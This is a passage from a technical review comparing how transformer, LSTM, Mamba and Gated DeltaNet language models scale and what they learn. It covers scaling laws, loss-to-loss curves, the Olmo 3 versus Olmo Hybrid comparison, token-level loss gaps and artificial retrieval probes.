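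The comparison cannot isolate the effect of architecture because the models differed in other ways too. Mamba-2 had 2.7 billion weights and was trained only to predict the next token, while the transformers had 27 to 70 billion weights and were also trained to follow instructions. The transformers' training data were not matched with Mamba-2's, and their vocabularies were three to five times as large. Hryszko acknowledges that the instruction training is a possible confound and warns that one Mamba-2 model can't represent all models of its type.

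The transformers' figures are also hard to believe. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, as in Llama, an entropic deviation of 0.338 means an average entropy of $0.662 \times \ln 128{,}000$, or about 7.8 nats. This is equivalent to choosing among about 2,400 equally likely tokens, which is far too uncertain for a capable model writing ordinary text. The same calculation for Mamba-2, with a vocabulary of 50,000, gives 3.6 nats, or about 35 equally likely tokens, which is much more plausible.

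The other figures in the table suggest a possible cause. A quantity between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.338 can have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{0.338 \times 0.662}$, or 0.47, and it reaches this only if every value is exactly 0 or 1. The transformers' standard deviation of 0.44 is close to that limit, so their recorded distributions must have been almost flat at many positions and have put nearly all the probability on one token at many others. Temperature has little effect on either kind of distribution, which would explain why changing it barely affected the transformers' results. An error in recording the transformers' probabilities could produce this pattern, though the published figures don't prove that one occurred. Measuring entropic deviation in the Parc models would be a fairer test, since they share a vocabulary and training text across architectures and none has had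 instruction training.

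## Loss curves and benchmark scores across architectures

Scaling studies examine architectures beyond the early stage of training that the Parc models covered. Researchers train each architecture at many sizes, plot the loss against the number of weights, training tokens or arithmetic operations, and fit a curve. The curves show more about how fast an architecture learns than about what it learns.

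### How far LSTMs fall behind

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer's loss falls as a power law when its size, training data or computing budget grows. The paper also compared transformers with LSTMs trained on the same web pages and with the same context of 1,024 tokens. An LSTM did as well as a transformer with the same number of weights on tokens near the start of the context, but did worse on later tokens. The LSTMs apparently made less use of distant text, which fits the copying results on small models.

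*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports how the gap between LSTMs and transformers changes with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats. The estimated factor was about 77 for 2017 computing budgets. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets gave 352, even for an early transformer design. Undoing four later refinements to the transformer barely changed the slope of its loss curve.

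*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gave a much lower estimate earlier. It compared 103 published transformers with 127 other models, most of them recurrent, and credited the transformer with a factor of about 7, which was 20% of the gains from better algorithms over nine years on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains in their reconstruction to the move from LSTMs to transformers.

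A widening gap in efficiency doesn't mean that the two architectures are heading for different functions. Suppose both approach the same lowest loss $E$ as the computing budget $C$ grows, but at different rates:

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = E + a\,C^{-p}, \qquad L_{\text{transformer}} = E + b\,C^{-q}$$

An LSTM trained with budget $C$ then uses $(a/b)^{1/q}\,C^{1-p/q}$ times as much compute as a transformer with the same loss. If $q$ is larger than $p$, this factor grows without limit as $C$ increases, even though both losses approach $E$. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a common limit by subtracting the same 1.9 nats from both curves before fitting them, so their results can't show whether an LSTM's loss would ever catch up with a transformer's.

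The 2023 figure is also a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights. The LSTMs had one layer (a second made them worse). Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings might improve the LSTM's curve.

### What linear RNNs changed

Modern recurrent models have mostly closed the gap with transformers in average loss. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compared Llama-2-style transformers with xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM whose main layers have a linear update. For both architectures, the exponent of the loss curve stayed constant as training tokens per weight increased.

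Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, linear RNNs and hybrids on identical data with the same optimizer settings. In both hybrids, one layer in four is an attention layer. The table gives the loss in bits per byte (lower is better), averaged over benchmark questions in mathematics, code and general knowledge.

| Architecture | 60M weights | 370M | 760M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.839 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
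| Gated DeltaNet | 1.080 | 0.795 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Mamba-2 | 1.146 | 0.843 | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 1.077 | 0.799 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 1.130 | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.698 |

At the largest size, the transformer and the pure Gated DeltaNet model differ by 0.005, while the two pure recurrent models differ by 0.041. So the choice of recurrent layer matters more here than the choice between recurrence and attention. Models in the same size column have somewhat different numbers of weights, so small differences mean little.

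*Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, an Interconnects newsletter article by a member of the team, ranks the Gated DeltaNet hybrid first, followed by pure Gated DeltaNet, the transformer and the two Mamba-2 models. According to the article, the gaps persisted as the models grew, but the table only partly supports this. Pure Gated DeltaNet's lead over the transformer shrank from 0.075 to 0.005, and the Mamba-2 hybrid was ahead of the transformer at every size below 1 billion weights.

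### Whether scaling laws belong to the data

When different architectures have loss curves of similar shape, the shape may come mainly from the data. One version of this argument starts from the observation that text contains a few very common patterns and an ever longer list of rarer ones. Suppose that learning the $k$-th most important pattern lowers the loss in proportion to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. After a model has learned the first $n$ patterns, the loss that it could still remove is proportional to

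$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

If a model ten times as large learns ten times as many patterns, its loss follows a power law whose exponent $\alpha$ is set by the text. The architecture then affects only the coefficients, since one design may learn more patterns per weight or per token than another. More formally, the patterns are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix (the directions in which the data vary), and a network learns those with the largest eigenvalues first. This order is proven for linear networks and conjectured for others.

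The argument applies only to architectures that are expressive enough, so weaker ones such as LSTMs could scale worse without contradicting it. That would reconcile it with the results of Gundlach and colleagues. But the exception needs a test of "expressive enough" that doesn't rely on the scaling curve. Otherwise, any architecture with a different scaling exponent could be dismissed as too weak, and no result could count against the argument.

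### Loss-to-loss curves

Even if two architectures had the same exponent, models with equal loss might have learned different things. A loss-to-loss curve tests this more directly by plotting a model's loss on one dataset, such as web text, against its loss on another, such as the correct answers to exam questions. As the model grows or trains for longer, both losses fall and the point moves along the curve. A more efficient architecture moves along it sooner. If two architectures follow the same curve, models with equal loss on the web text also have equal loss on the exam answers. Separate curves would mean that the architectures acquire different skills as their losses fall.

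Kaplan and colleagues found an early version of this regularity within transformers. Their models' loss on books and Wikipedia depended almost entirely on their loss on the web pages used for training, not on the models' depth or how long they had trained.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, extended the comparison to different architectures, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They trained Llama-3 transformers and Mamba models with up to about 420 million weights on three collections of text, and added published models from other groups. The curves mostly followed a shifted power law:

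$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

Here $L_x$ and $L_y$ are the losses on the two datasets, and $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that a model trained on the given text can reach on them. The researchers then changed one factor at a time. Changing the training text shifted the curve a lot, and even removing duplicates from the Pile shifted it slightly. Changing the tokenizer or architecture had little effect, and changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings had almost none.

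The table shows the losses of a few example pairs of models, each after training on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu and C4 are collections of web pages, the version of the Pile used here excludes copyrighted material, and ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions.

| Training text | Architecture | Same text | The Pile | ARC-Easy | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 4.02 | 5.27 | 3.88 |
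| | Llama | 2.90 | 3.89 | 5.73 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 4.13 | 6.34 | 4.75 |
| | Llama | 3.17 | 4.05 | 6.25 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 2.75 | 6.07 | 4.70 |
| | Llama | 2.75 | 2.75 | 5.96 | 4.68 |

Averaged across the tests, the two architectures' losses differ by at most 0.16, while changing Mamba's training text from FineWeb-Edu to C4 raises its loss by 0.87. This is the best quantitative support so far for Betker's view that the dataset matters more than the architecture. The architectures differ more on individual tests. After training on FineWeb-Edu, the two models have the same loss on that text, but Mamba's loss on ARC-Easy is 0.46 lower. Mamba's ARC-Easy loss is higher with the other two training texts, so this difference may be partly chance.

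The losses on the Pile show a more consistent difference. With either web collection as training data, Mamba had a higher loss on the Pile than Llama, although the two had equal losses on their own training text. The same happened in two pairs of slightly smaller models, and the four gaps range from 0.08 to 0.17. Architecture therefore seems to have a small effect on how well a model transfers to unfamiliar text.

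Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether models that share a curve also behave alike. Their test questions were short and their experiments used contexts of at most about 3,000 tokens, so the study wouldn't detect the differences in long-range recall that appeared between the architectures on artificial tasks.

### Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) produced the closest large-scale comparison between a transformer and a hybrid. It had already trained the transformer, Olmo 3 7B, when Merrill and colleagues built Olmo Hybrid as its counterpart.

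| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6.8 billion | 7.0 billion |
| Attention or recurrent heads per layer | 32 | 30 |
| Training speed in a trial run (tokens per second) | 8,000 | 8,200 |
| Three of every four layers | Attention to the last 4,096 tokens | Gated DeltaNet |
| Pretraining data | Olmo 3 7B mix | Improved mix from Olmo 3 32B |
| Learning-rate schedule | Piecewise | Cosine |

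The hybrid has fewer heads because a Gated DeltaNet head needs more weights, and removing two heads kept the models close in size and speed. The most important mismatch is the training data, since data was the factor that moved the loss-to-loss curves most. Merrill and colleagues report that an early trial of the hybrid on the Olmo 3 7B mix showed similar trends, but the trial covered only the beginning of training.

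Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's final loss on Common Crawl web pages with 35% fewer tokens and its final MMLU score with 49% fewer. On six other benchmarks, it matched Olmo 3's final scores with 19% to 58% fewer tokens. Because the models trained at about the same speed, the reductions in compute were similar.

A large saving in tokens can correspond to a small difference in loss. At the end of pretraining, the average loss on 11 collections of text was 2.14 nats for the hybrid and 2.17 for Olmo 3 7B. Olmo 3 32B reached 2.02, so going from 7 to 32 billion weights lowered the loss about five times as much as the new architecture did. By the curve Merrill and colleagues fitted to small transformers, training Olmo 3 7B on 35% fewer tokens would have raised its loss by about 0.015 nats. A modest improvement in the data mix could therefore explain much of the saving.

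The two models also had different skills at equal loss. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's final loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens. By then it had passed Olmo 3's final MMLU score, but it was still behind on the benchmark with the 19% saving. The change in data may have caused some of these differences.

### Benchmark scores, with the losses

After pretraining, both models went through mid-training (a shorter run on selected data) and then training on long documents. Each cell gives Olmo 3's score first and the hybrid's second. Ai2 had not used the tests in the last four rows while developing Olmo 3.

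| Benchmark | After pretraining | After mid-training | After long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 / 27.0 | 59.8 / 61.2 | 54.6 / 55.1 |
| Code | 19.6 / 17.1 | 32.1 / 32.9 | 30.9 / 32.4 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 / 67.4 | 67.3 / 70.9 | 66.2 / 70.0 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 / 75.5 | 78.2 / 81.3 | 78.2 / 80.4 |
| General question answering | 68.5 / 66.8 | 71.3 / 73.6 | 72.5 / 72.9 |
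| LBPP (programming) | 6.3 / 2.9 | 17.8 / 17.7 | 17.7 / 16.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 48.6 / 52.2 | 65.9 / 68.6 | 64.0 / 65.2 |
| MMLU Pro | 31.2 / 35.7 | 36.6 / 43.1 | 37.2 / 41.7 |
| DM Math | 15.7 / 13.2 | 23.8 / 23.7 | 23.6 / 23.4 |

After pretraining, the hybrid was clearly better at multiple choice but worse at code, general question answering and one of the mathematics tests. The result for code fits poorly with the theory behind the model, since running a program was the main example of a task that a hybrid can represent and a transformer can't. Mid-training removed most of these deficits, so they don't reflect a fixed limit of the architecture. However, the hybrid's mid-training used more heavily filtered data and a doubled batch size, so this stage doesn't test architecture alone.

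The two models' scores differ more on some individual benchmarks than on average. On CoQA, where a model answers questions about a passage in its own words, the final hybrid scored 67.4 and Olmo 3 scored 72.8. On a multiple-choice version of the same test, the hybrid was slightly ahead (93.9 against 92.5). Because the comparison includes only one model of each kind, such a difference could be due to chance.

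Merrill and colleagues tested performance on long texts with RULER, a set of artificial tasks that involve finding, tracking and combining information. Models need some adjustment to read texts longer than those in pretraining. YaRN, the method used for Olmo 3, rescales the position encoding, while DroPE removes it.

| Length of text (tokens) | Olmo 3, YaRN | Hybrid, YaRN | Hybrid, DroPE |
|---|---|---|---|
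| 4,000 | 95.8 | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| 8,000 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 89.8 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 32,000 | 78.9 | 84.7 | 86.2 |
| 64,000 | 70.9 | 76.9 | 85.0 |

The released hybrid leads Olmo 3 by 14.1 points at the longest length, but the lead is 6.0 points when both models use the same method. The hybrid trails at the shortest length. Three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, so the hybrid replaced short-range attention with a recurrent state that can carry information from the whole text. A transformer with full attention in every layer might do better than Olmo 3 on these tasks.

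### How certain the savings are

The small models avoid the mismatch in data. Merrill and colleagues trained seven sizes of each architecture, recorded the loss at five points in each run, and fitted the formula

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of tokens, and $E$ the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. If two architectures have the same $E$, they end up with equal loss and differ only in speed. Different values of $E$ would mean that at least one of them never learns the true distribution.

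With all five parameters free, the uncertainty was too large to separate the architectures. *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026), Ai2's announcement, says these differences "aren't statistically conclusive". Merrill and colleagues then fixed both exponents at 0.22. This gave a data coefficient $B$ of 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, with 95% intervals that don't overlap. If $E$ and $A$ were equal, the hybrid would need only $(83.7/94.9)^{1/0.22}$, or about 56%, of the transformer's tokens to reach the same loss, because the small exponent magnifies the 12% difference in $B$.

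The hybrid had the lower $E$ when the exponents were free and the transformer did when they were fixed, but the intervals overlapped in both fits. So the experiments support a difference in speed but aren't enough to tell whether the final loss also differs.

The projections to larger models are also uncertain. From the free fit, Merrill and colleagues estimate that a transformer with 7 billion weights needs 1.68 times as many tokens as a hybrid, with an interval from 0.91 to 3.47. At 70 billion weights the estimate is 1.89, with an interval from 0.71 to 5.81. Of the six sizes they project, only 3 billion has an interval that excludes 1, the ratio at which both architectures need the same number of tokens. The intervals may be too narrow, because they come from resampling the measurements as if they were independent, although each training run supplied five.

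### Why expressivity might speed up learning

It isn't obvious why being able to track swaps should help a model answer MMLU questions. Merrill and colleagues build their explanation on the quantization model of scaling, which resembles the argument from patterns in the data. The quantization model treats language modelling as many separate tasks. Each token depends on one task, and the $k$-th task occurs with probability proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. A language model learns a task once it has seen $T$ tokens that depend on it, and its loss on such tokens then drops by $\Delta$.

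They add the assumption that an architecture can't fully express a random fraction $\epsilon$ of the tasks. A model can still approximate such a task, for instance by memorizing common cases, but needs more examples ($T'$) and may gain less ($\Delta'$). The lowest possible loss and the data coefficient become

$$L_\infty = L_0 - (1-\epsilon)\Delta - \epsilon\Delta'$$

$$B = (1-\epsilon)\,\Delta\, T^{\alpha/(\alpha+1)} + \epsilon\,\Delta'\, T'^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

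where $L_0$ is the loss on tokens whose task the model hasn't learned. The exponent of the loss curve, $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, comes from the frequencies of the tasks and so from the data. As an example, suppose that one task in ten is inexpressible and takes 100 times as many examples, but that the eventual gain is the same. With an exponent of 0.22, $B$ rises by about 18%, and the model needs roughly twice as many tokens overall.

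Under the theory, the less expressive architecture stays worse however long it trains if $\Delta'$ is smaller than $\Delta$, but eventually catches up if the two are equal. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the second case, in which the architectures differ only in the number of examples they need, fits their measurements best.

They also report evidence against state tracking as the source of the hybrid's advantage. Removing negative eigenvalues cut their hybrid's accuracy after 128 variable swaps from 100% to 36%, but made almost no difference on the benchmark questions at 1 billion weights (0.667 bits per byte without them and 0.669 with them). State tracking, the ability that the theory emphasizes, therefore contributed little to prediction at this scale. Gated DeltaNet may be more expressive in some other way, or it may be easier to train. Sudden jumps in the gradient became more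 frequent during Olmo 3's training, but not during the hybrid's.

### Similar scores with different skills

Models of different architectures that predict text equally well usually get similar scores on short questions about facts and common sense. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, a Mamba model and a Mamba-2 model, each with about 8 billion weights, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens with the same training settings. Average accuracy on five common benchmarks was 67.9% for the transformer, 68.1% for Mamba and 68.6% for Mamba-2. Architectures differ most clearly in how well they recall information from the context, and this difference persists in large models.

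The same models differed greatly on MMLU. In its standard format, the prompt lists four answers labelled A to D, and the model's choice is the letter it gives the highest probability. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluation compares the probabilities of the full answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent after five worked examples.

| Format and training tokens | Transformer | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
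|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1.1 trillion | 46.3 | 28.0 | 29.2 |
| Cloze, 1.1 trillion | 39.2 | 39.3 | 38.2 |
| Standard, 3.5 trillion | 50.1 | not trained | 48.7 |

In the standard MMLU format, the recurrent models barely beat guessing, but in the cloze format they did as well as the transformer. They evidently had the same knowledge but hadn't yet learned to connect an answer with its letter. Mamba-2 had almost caught up by 3.5 trillion tokens, so the models differed in how quickly they learned this. The gap is also a problem for the experiment Betker proposed, which would match models by MMLU score. At 1.1 trillion tokens, that would have paired the Mamba models with a transformer that knew much less.

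More training did not remove the transformer's advantage at looking up numbers in a phone book. The transformer gave the right number almost every time in lists of up to 4,096 tokens, the length of the longest texts in its training. Both recurrent models began to fail at about 500 tokens, and Mamba-2 still did after training on 3.5 trillion tokens. Their wrong answers usually had several digits right, so the state held an imprecise copy of the list. Naming the person before showing the list helped, but their accuracy still fell well before 4,096 tokens.

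Waleffe and colleagues also trained a hybrid with 4 attention layers out of 56. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, it beat the transformer by an average of 2.65 points on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, where it had trailed for the first 1.5 trillion tokens. A version adapted to long texts perfectly answered questions about phone books more than 150,000 tokens long. Adding a few attention layers was therefore enough for the model to learn a skill that the pure recurrent model had failed to learn from the same data.

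## Token-by-token comparison of a matched transformer and hybrid

An average loss combines millions of predictions, so it can't show whether two models find the same tokens difficult. Li and Merrill therefore gave Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B the same texts and compared the probabilities that the models assigned to each actual next token. The texts included books, news, Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, as well as Python, HTML and LaTeX files, in blocks of 8,192 tokens. For the token $x_i$ at position $i$, the gap between the models is

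$$\Delta_i = \ln p_{\text{hybrid}}(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \ln p_{\text{transformer}}(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The loss gap equals the transformer's loss minus the hybrid's, so a positive gap means the hybrid predicted the token better. For example, if the transformer gives "Anna" a probability of 0.60, a gap of 0.04 nats means the hybrid gives it about 0.62.

### Content words, brackets and repeated text

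The hybrid had the lower average loss on most kinds of token. In prose, the mean gap was 0.0384 nats on content words (mainly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and 0.0238 nats on function words such as "the" and "of". The hybrid therefore gave the right content word about 3.9% more probability and the right function word about 2.4% more. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) reports that the advantage was especially large on adverbs and adjectives. In code and markup, the hybrid did best compared with the transformer on tokens that a writer can choose fairly freely, such as variable names, comments and the visible text of web pages.

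The gap also tended to be larger for grammatical categories with many different words. One exception was "there" in phrases like "there is a problem", where the hybrid had an unusually large advantage even though the category is tiny. Li and Merrill suggest that "there" often introduces something new, so predicting it may depend on what the text has covered so far.

The hybrid's advantage was larger on opening brackets than on closing ones in all seven kinds of text compared. The difference ranged from 0.010 nats in HTML to 0.077 in news, and the 95% interval excluded zero for every kind except books. The earlier text determines which closing bracket must come next, though not when, whereas a writer can open a bracket almost anywhere.

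The advantage shrank quickly as repeated passages got longer and was close to zero for the longest, which had 16 tokens. A token completes a repeated n-gram if the run of $n$ tokens ending with it has already occurred in the text. For example, if an article mentions "the Lower Danube Fisheries Commission" twice and each word is one token, the second "Commission" completes a repeated 5-gram, and a model can predict it from the first mention.

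### How much difficulty explains

The architectures may handle repetition differently even if the gap on repeated text is near zero. When both models are almost certain of the right token, both losses are close to zero, so the gap is too. Content words are also harder to predict than function words, so any slightly better model would probably gain more on them. Suppose one model's loss is 1.5% lower than another's on every token. The gap would then be 0.039 nats where the loss is 2.6 nats, 0.024 where it is 1.6, and almost nothing where it is already near zero. This roughly matches the observed pattern, which could therefore arise without any difference in the models' skills.

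Comparing Olmo 3 with a slightly larger or longer-trained transformer would show how much of the pattern appears without a change of architecture. Li and Merrill do not report such a comparison, but they did adjust for difficulty statistically. They fitted a linear regression to the gaps on 62 million tokens of prose, controlling for the two models' average loss on each token, its frequency, its position and whether it repeated earlier text. After these adjustments, the gap was 0.0013 nats above average on content words and 0.0022 below average on function words. The remaining difference of 0.0035 nats is statistically clear but only about a quarter of the raw difference of 0.0146. The adjustment may also have removed some of the real effect, if architecture matters most on difficult tokens.

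The regression explains only about 0.2% of the variation in the gap from token to token, which implies that the two models' individual predictions differ much more than the averages do. If content words and function words each make up about 40% of the tokens, the raw difference between their means contributes a variance of about 0.00004. That can be at most 0.2% of the total variance, so the total is at least 0.02 and the standard deviation of the gap is at least 0.14 nats. This is several times the mean gap, so many tokens probably favour the transformer. It is unknown whether two transformers with different seeds would differ by as much.

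### Three artificial probes

We can't tell from natural text what a model has to compute to predict a given word, so Li and Merrill wrote three kinds of test text. Each has 32 to 1,024 tokens between a piece of information and the token that depends on it.

- **Pronoun memory.** The text introduces a man and a woman with different roles, such as a baker and a surgeon. After some filler, it mentions one role, and the model must choose between "he" and "she".
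- **Entity tracking.** The text gives two people of the same gender different attributes. It later asks which of them has a particular attribute, and the model must choose the right name.
- **Structural closure.** The text opens a bracket or an HTML tag, and the test measures the loss on the token that closes it.

The hybrid usually did better on pronouns and had a clearer lead on names. At intermediate distances, the transformer chose the right name less often than chance. On closing tokens, the transformer had the lower loss at every distance. All three probes require information from earlier in the text, so distance alone can't explain which model does better.

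Li and Merrill interpret the first two results as evidence that recurrence helps a model maintain information about people and their roles. But the roles in these texts never change. A model could answer by finding the earlier mention of "surgeon" and the name beside it, which should suit attention. The theory of state tracking concerns sequences of changes, so it doesn't predict the transformer's failure here. The transformer's below-chance scores also suggest that something in the template led it to choose the wrong name.

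### Equal average loss at 1 billion weights

The Olmo pair is an imperfect test of whether architectures learn the same function, because the hybrid had a somewhat better data mix and both models contain attention. Li and Merrill therefore also tested three models of about 1 billion weights from Merrill and colleagues' scaling experiments: a transformer, a hybrid and a pure recurrent network made of Gated DeltaNet layers, all trained on the same data. They evaluated each model at several points between about 10 and 160 training tokens per weight.

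They calculated each model's loss on all tokens and on two subsets, and they call the subset losses filtered losses. One subset contained content words from the ten grammatical categories where the hybrid most outperformed the transformer at 7 billion weights, excluding any token that completed a repeated n-gram of one to four tokens. Taken literally, this rule leaves only tokens that have not yet appeared in the text. The other subset contained only tokens that completed a repeated 5-gram.

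| Tokens | Pure recurrent network against transformer | Hybrid against transformer |
|---|---|---|
| All | About equal, especially late in training | Lower loss, by at most about 0.06 nats |
| New content words | Lower loss | Lower loss, by at most about 0.12 nats |
| Repeated 5-grams | Higher loss, by about 0.10 to 0.20 nats | Close |

The recurrent network and the transformer therefore had nearly the same average loss but different strengths. The recurrent network gave the right token about 10% to 18% less probability on repeated 5-grams, but made up for this by predicting new content words better. Neither model was better overall, so a difference in overall quality can't explain this result. These models, trained on identical text, are a real case of the invented example in which two models have equal loss but different predictions.

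The weakness in copying barely changes the average loss because it affects few tokens. If 5% of tokens complete a repeated 5-gram, a loss 0.15 nats higher on those tokens raises the average by only 0.0075 nats. An advantage of about 0.008 nats on the other tokens would cancel this increase.

The pure recurrent network had the most weights of the three models. Its extra weights may account for some of its advantage on content words, but they make its weakness on repeated text more striking. The comparison also includes only one training run of each architecture.

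Earlier recurrent models had the same weakness to a greater degree. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers and several alternatives on 10 billion tokens of the Pile. They separated the tokens that completed a word pair that had already appeared in the text but was uncommon in the training data. These tokens made up 6.4% of the total and accounted for 82% of the average gap between the transformers and the alternatives. The table shows the losses in nats for two models of about 350 million weights.

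| | All tokens | Repeated rare pairs | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.25 | 0.69 | 2.36 |
| RWKV | 2.28 | 1.34 | 2.35 |

On the repeated pairs, RWKV gave the right token only about half as much probability as the transformer. It was very slightly better on everything else. Hyena, another alternative, which is based on convolutions, had the same kind of weakness even when it was much larger than the transformer. A Hyena model with 1.4 billion weights predicted the repeated pairs less well than a transformer with 70 million. The smaller deficit in the Gated DeltaNet model may mean that recurrent layers have improved, but the two studies selected different tokens, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

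Li and Merrill also applied their filters to 30 pairs of checkpoints from the 7-billion-parameter models. At the end of training, the hybrid's advantage was 0.0317 nats on all tokens, 0.0646 on new content words and 0.0025 on repeated 5-grams. They had chosen the content-word categories using the final checkpoint, which partly guarantees a large gap at that checkpoint. But the gap on these words also exceeded the overall gap at all 29 earlier checkpoints.

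### Why the architecture might matter for only some tokens

Li and Merrill give two propositions about where architectures can differ. Let $\phi$ be the features of the preceding text that an architecture can compute, and let $p_\phi$ be the best prediction that uses only those features. For tokens of a given type $\tau$, such as nouns or closing brackets, the error is the KL divergence from the true distribution $p^*$ to $p_\phi$.

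The first proposition concerns tokens that the features fully determine. If $\phi$ always settles which token of type $\tau$ comes next, then

$$\mathrm{KL}_\tau(p^* \,\|\, p_\phi) = 0$$

Richer features can't improve on a perfect prediction. For example, a transformer and a hybrid can both find the earlier copy of a repeated passage, so adding recurrence helps little there. The pure recurrent network can't look back at the earlier text directly, so it does worse on repeated passages. However, the proposition describes the best possible predictor, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find the right features.

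The second proposition concerns types with few possible tokens. If $V_\tau$ is the set of tokens that can belong to the type, then

$$\mathrm{KL}_\tau(p^* \,\|\, p_\phi) \le \ln |V_\tau|$$

A predictor given only the type can spread its probability evenly over $V_\tau$, and its loss is then at most $\ln |V_\tau|$ nats higher than that of the perfect prediction. This limit is 1.1 nats for three kinds of closing bracket and 9.9 nats for 20,000 nouns. The maximum improvement from better features is therefore smaller for small classes.

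This bound is too loose to explain the measured gaps. For a class of 50 function words, it allows an error of 3.9 nats, more than 100 times the average gap of 0.0238 nats on such words. The proposition is consistent with a smaller advantage on function words, but also with a much larger one.

Neither proposition explains why recurrence should help with content words. Li and Merrill say they do not know why, but they hypothesize that recurrent layers may keep better track of the discourse, meaning the people and things in a text and how their situations change. For example, if a story has just said that Mary ended up with the book, a model that has kept track of this can expect words about reading.

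The evidence for the hypothesis is indirect. Li and Merrill did not trace the advantage to particular layers, and grammatical categories are only a rough guide to what a prediction requires. Their filter for new content words also removes the names of people already mentioned, which are the most obvious place to look for discourse tracking. An experiment by Merrill and colleagues counts somewhat against the hypothesis. Negative eigenvalues help a recurrent network track swaps, yet removing them from the pure recurrent network at 1 billion weights slightly improved its loss on benchmark questions, from 0.677 to 0.674 bits per byte. But following a story may mostly involve replacing old facts with new ones, which Gated DeltaNet can do without negative eigenvalues.

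### Other models and retrieval tasks

To see whether the patterns extend beyond the Olmo models, Li and Merrill repeated the analysis on the 8-billion-parameter models that Waleffe and colleagues trained at NVIDIA. The hybrid there uses Mamba-2 instead of Gated DeltaNet. Its advantage over the transformer was again larger on content words than on function words, by 0.0102 nats before adjustment and 0.0015 after. The advantage was also larger on opening brackets than on closing ones in all seven kinds of text, though only four of the differences were statistically clear. On repeated text, it fell from 0.0251 nats for single tokens to 0.0004 for runs of 16 tokens.

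This makes it unlikely that the patterns are an accident of one pair of training runs. It doesn't show that recurrence causes them, because NVIDIA's transformer and hybrid also differ in their position encoding, normalization and activation functions. The hybrid's lower overall loss could produce similar patterns too.

NVIDIA's pure Mamba-2 model gives less support to a simple division of labour between attention and recurrence. Relative to the transformer, it did worse on runs of 16 repeated tokens than on single repeated tokens, but only by 0.0176 nats. The corresponding change for the hybrid was larger (0.0247 nats), even though the hybrid has attention layers to copy with. Li and Merrill therefore caution that more recurrence does not consistently mean better or worse predictions.

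Artificial retrieval tasks also show that a hybrid doesn't always combine the strengths of its parts. *Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2026) compared transformers, Mamba models and hybrids of about 150 million weights. In one task, the models received a string of up to 100 tokens and a pair of tokens from it, and had to output the three tokens that followed the pair. Hybrids learned this fastest, with about a tenth of the examples that pure Mamba models needed. Transformers with a position encoding came in between, while those without one learned as slowly as Mamba.

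The other task was to report a token's position in a string of 200 tokens. The best transformer needed about 7 million examples and the hybrids about 12 million, while the pure Mamba models failed to learn the task from 20 million. Mamba first learned the positions near the beginning and end of the string, while the transformer learned all positions at about the same time.

Pantazopoulos and colleagues also tested inputs for which the training data don't determine the answer. They trained models on the first task until the models made no errors, then tested them on strings that contained the same pair several times, each time followed by different tokens. When the pair came before the string, Mamba-2 produced the last continuation in more than 80% of cases. The transformer and a hybrid with alternating layers produced each continuation about equally often. The models had identical scores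 on the training task but computed different functions on ambiguous inputs.

### The size of the gaps and seed variation

The differences between the two Olmo models are small relative to their total loss. The overall gap of 0.0317 nats is about 1.5% of Olmo 3's final loss of 2.17. The gap on new content words is larger, at 0.0646 nats, but it is still less than half the overall improvement of 0.15 nats from Olmo 3 7B to Olmo 3 32B.

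Studies of smaller transformers give some idea of how much the average loss varies by chance. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.008 nats for models with 300 million weights trained on only 200 million tokens. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports 0.0027 nats over five seeds of a model with 50 million weights trained on 6 billion tokens. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found between 0.0002 and 0.0032 nats for a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on three different samples of text.

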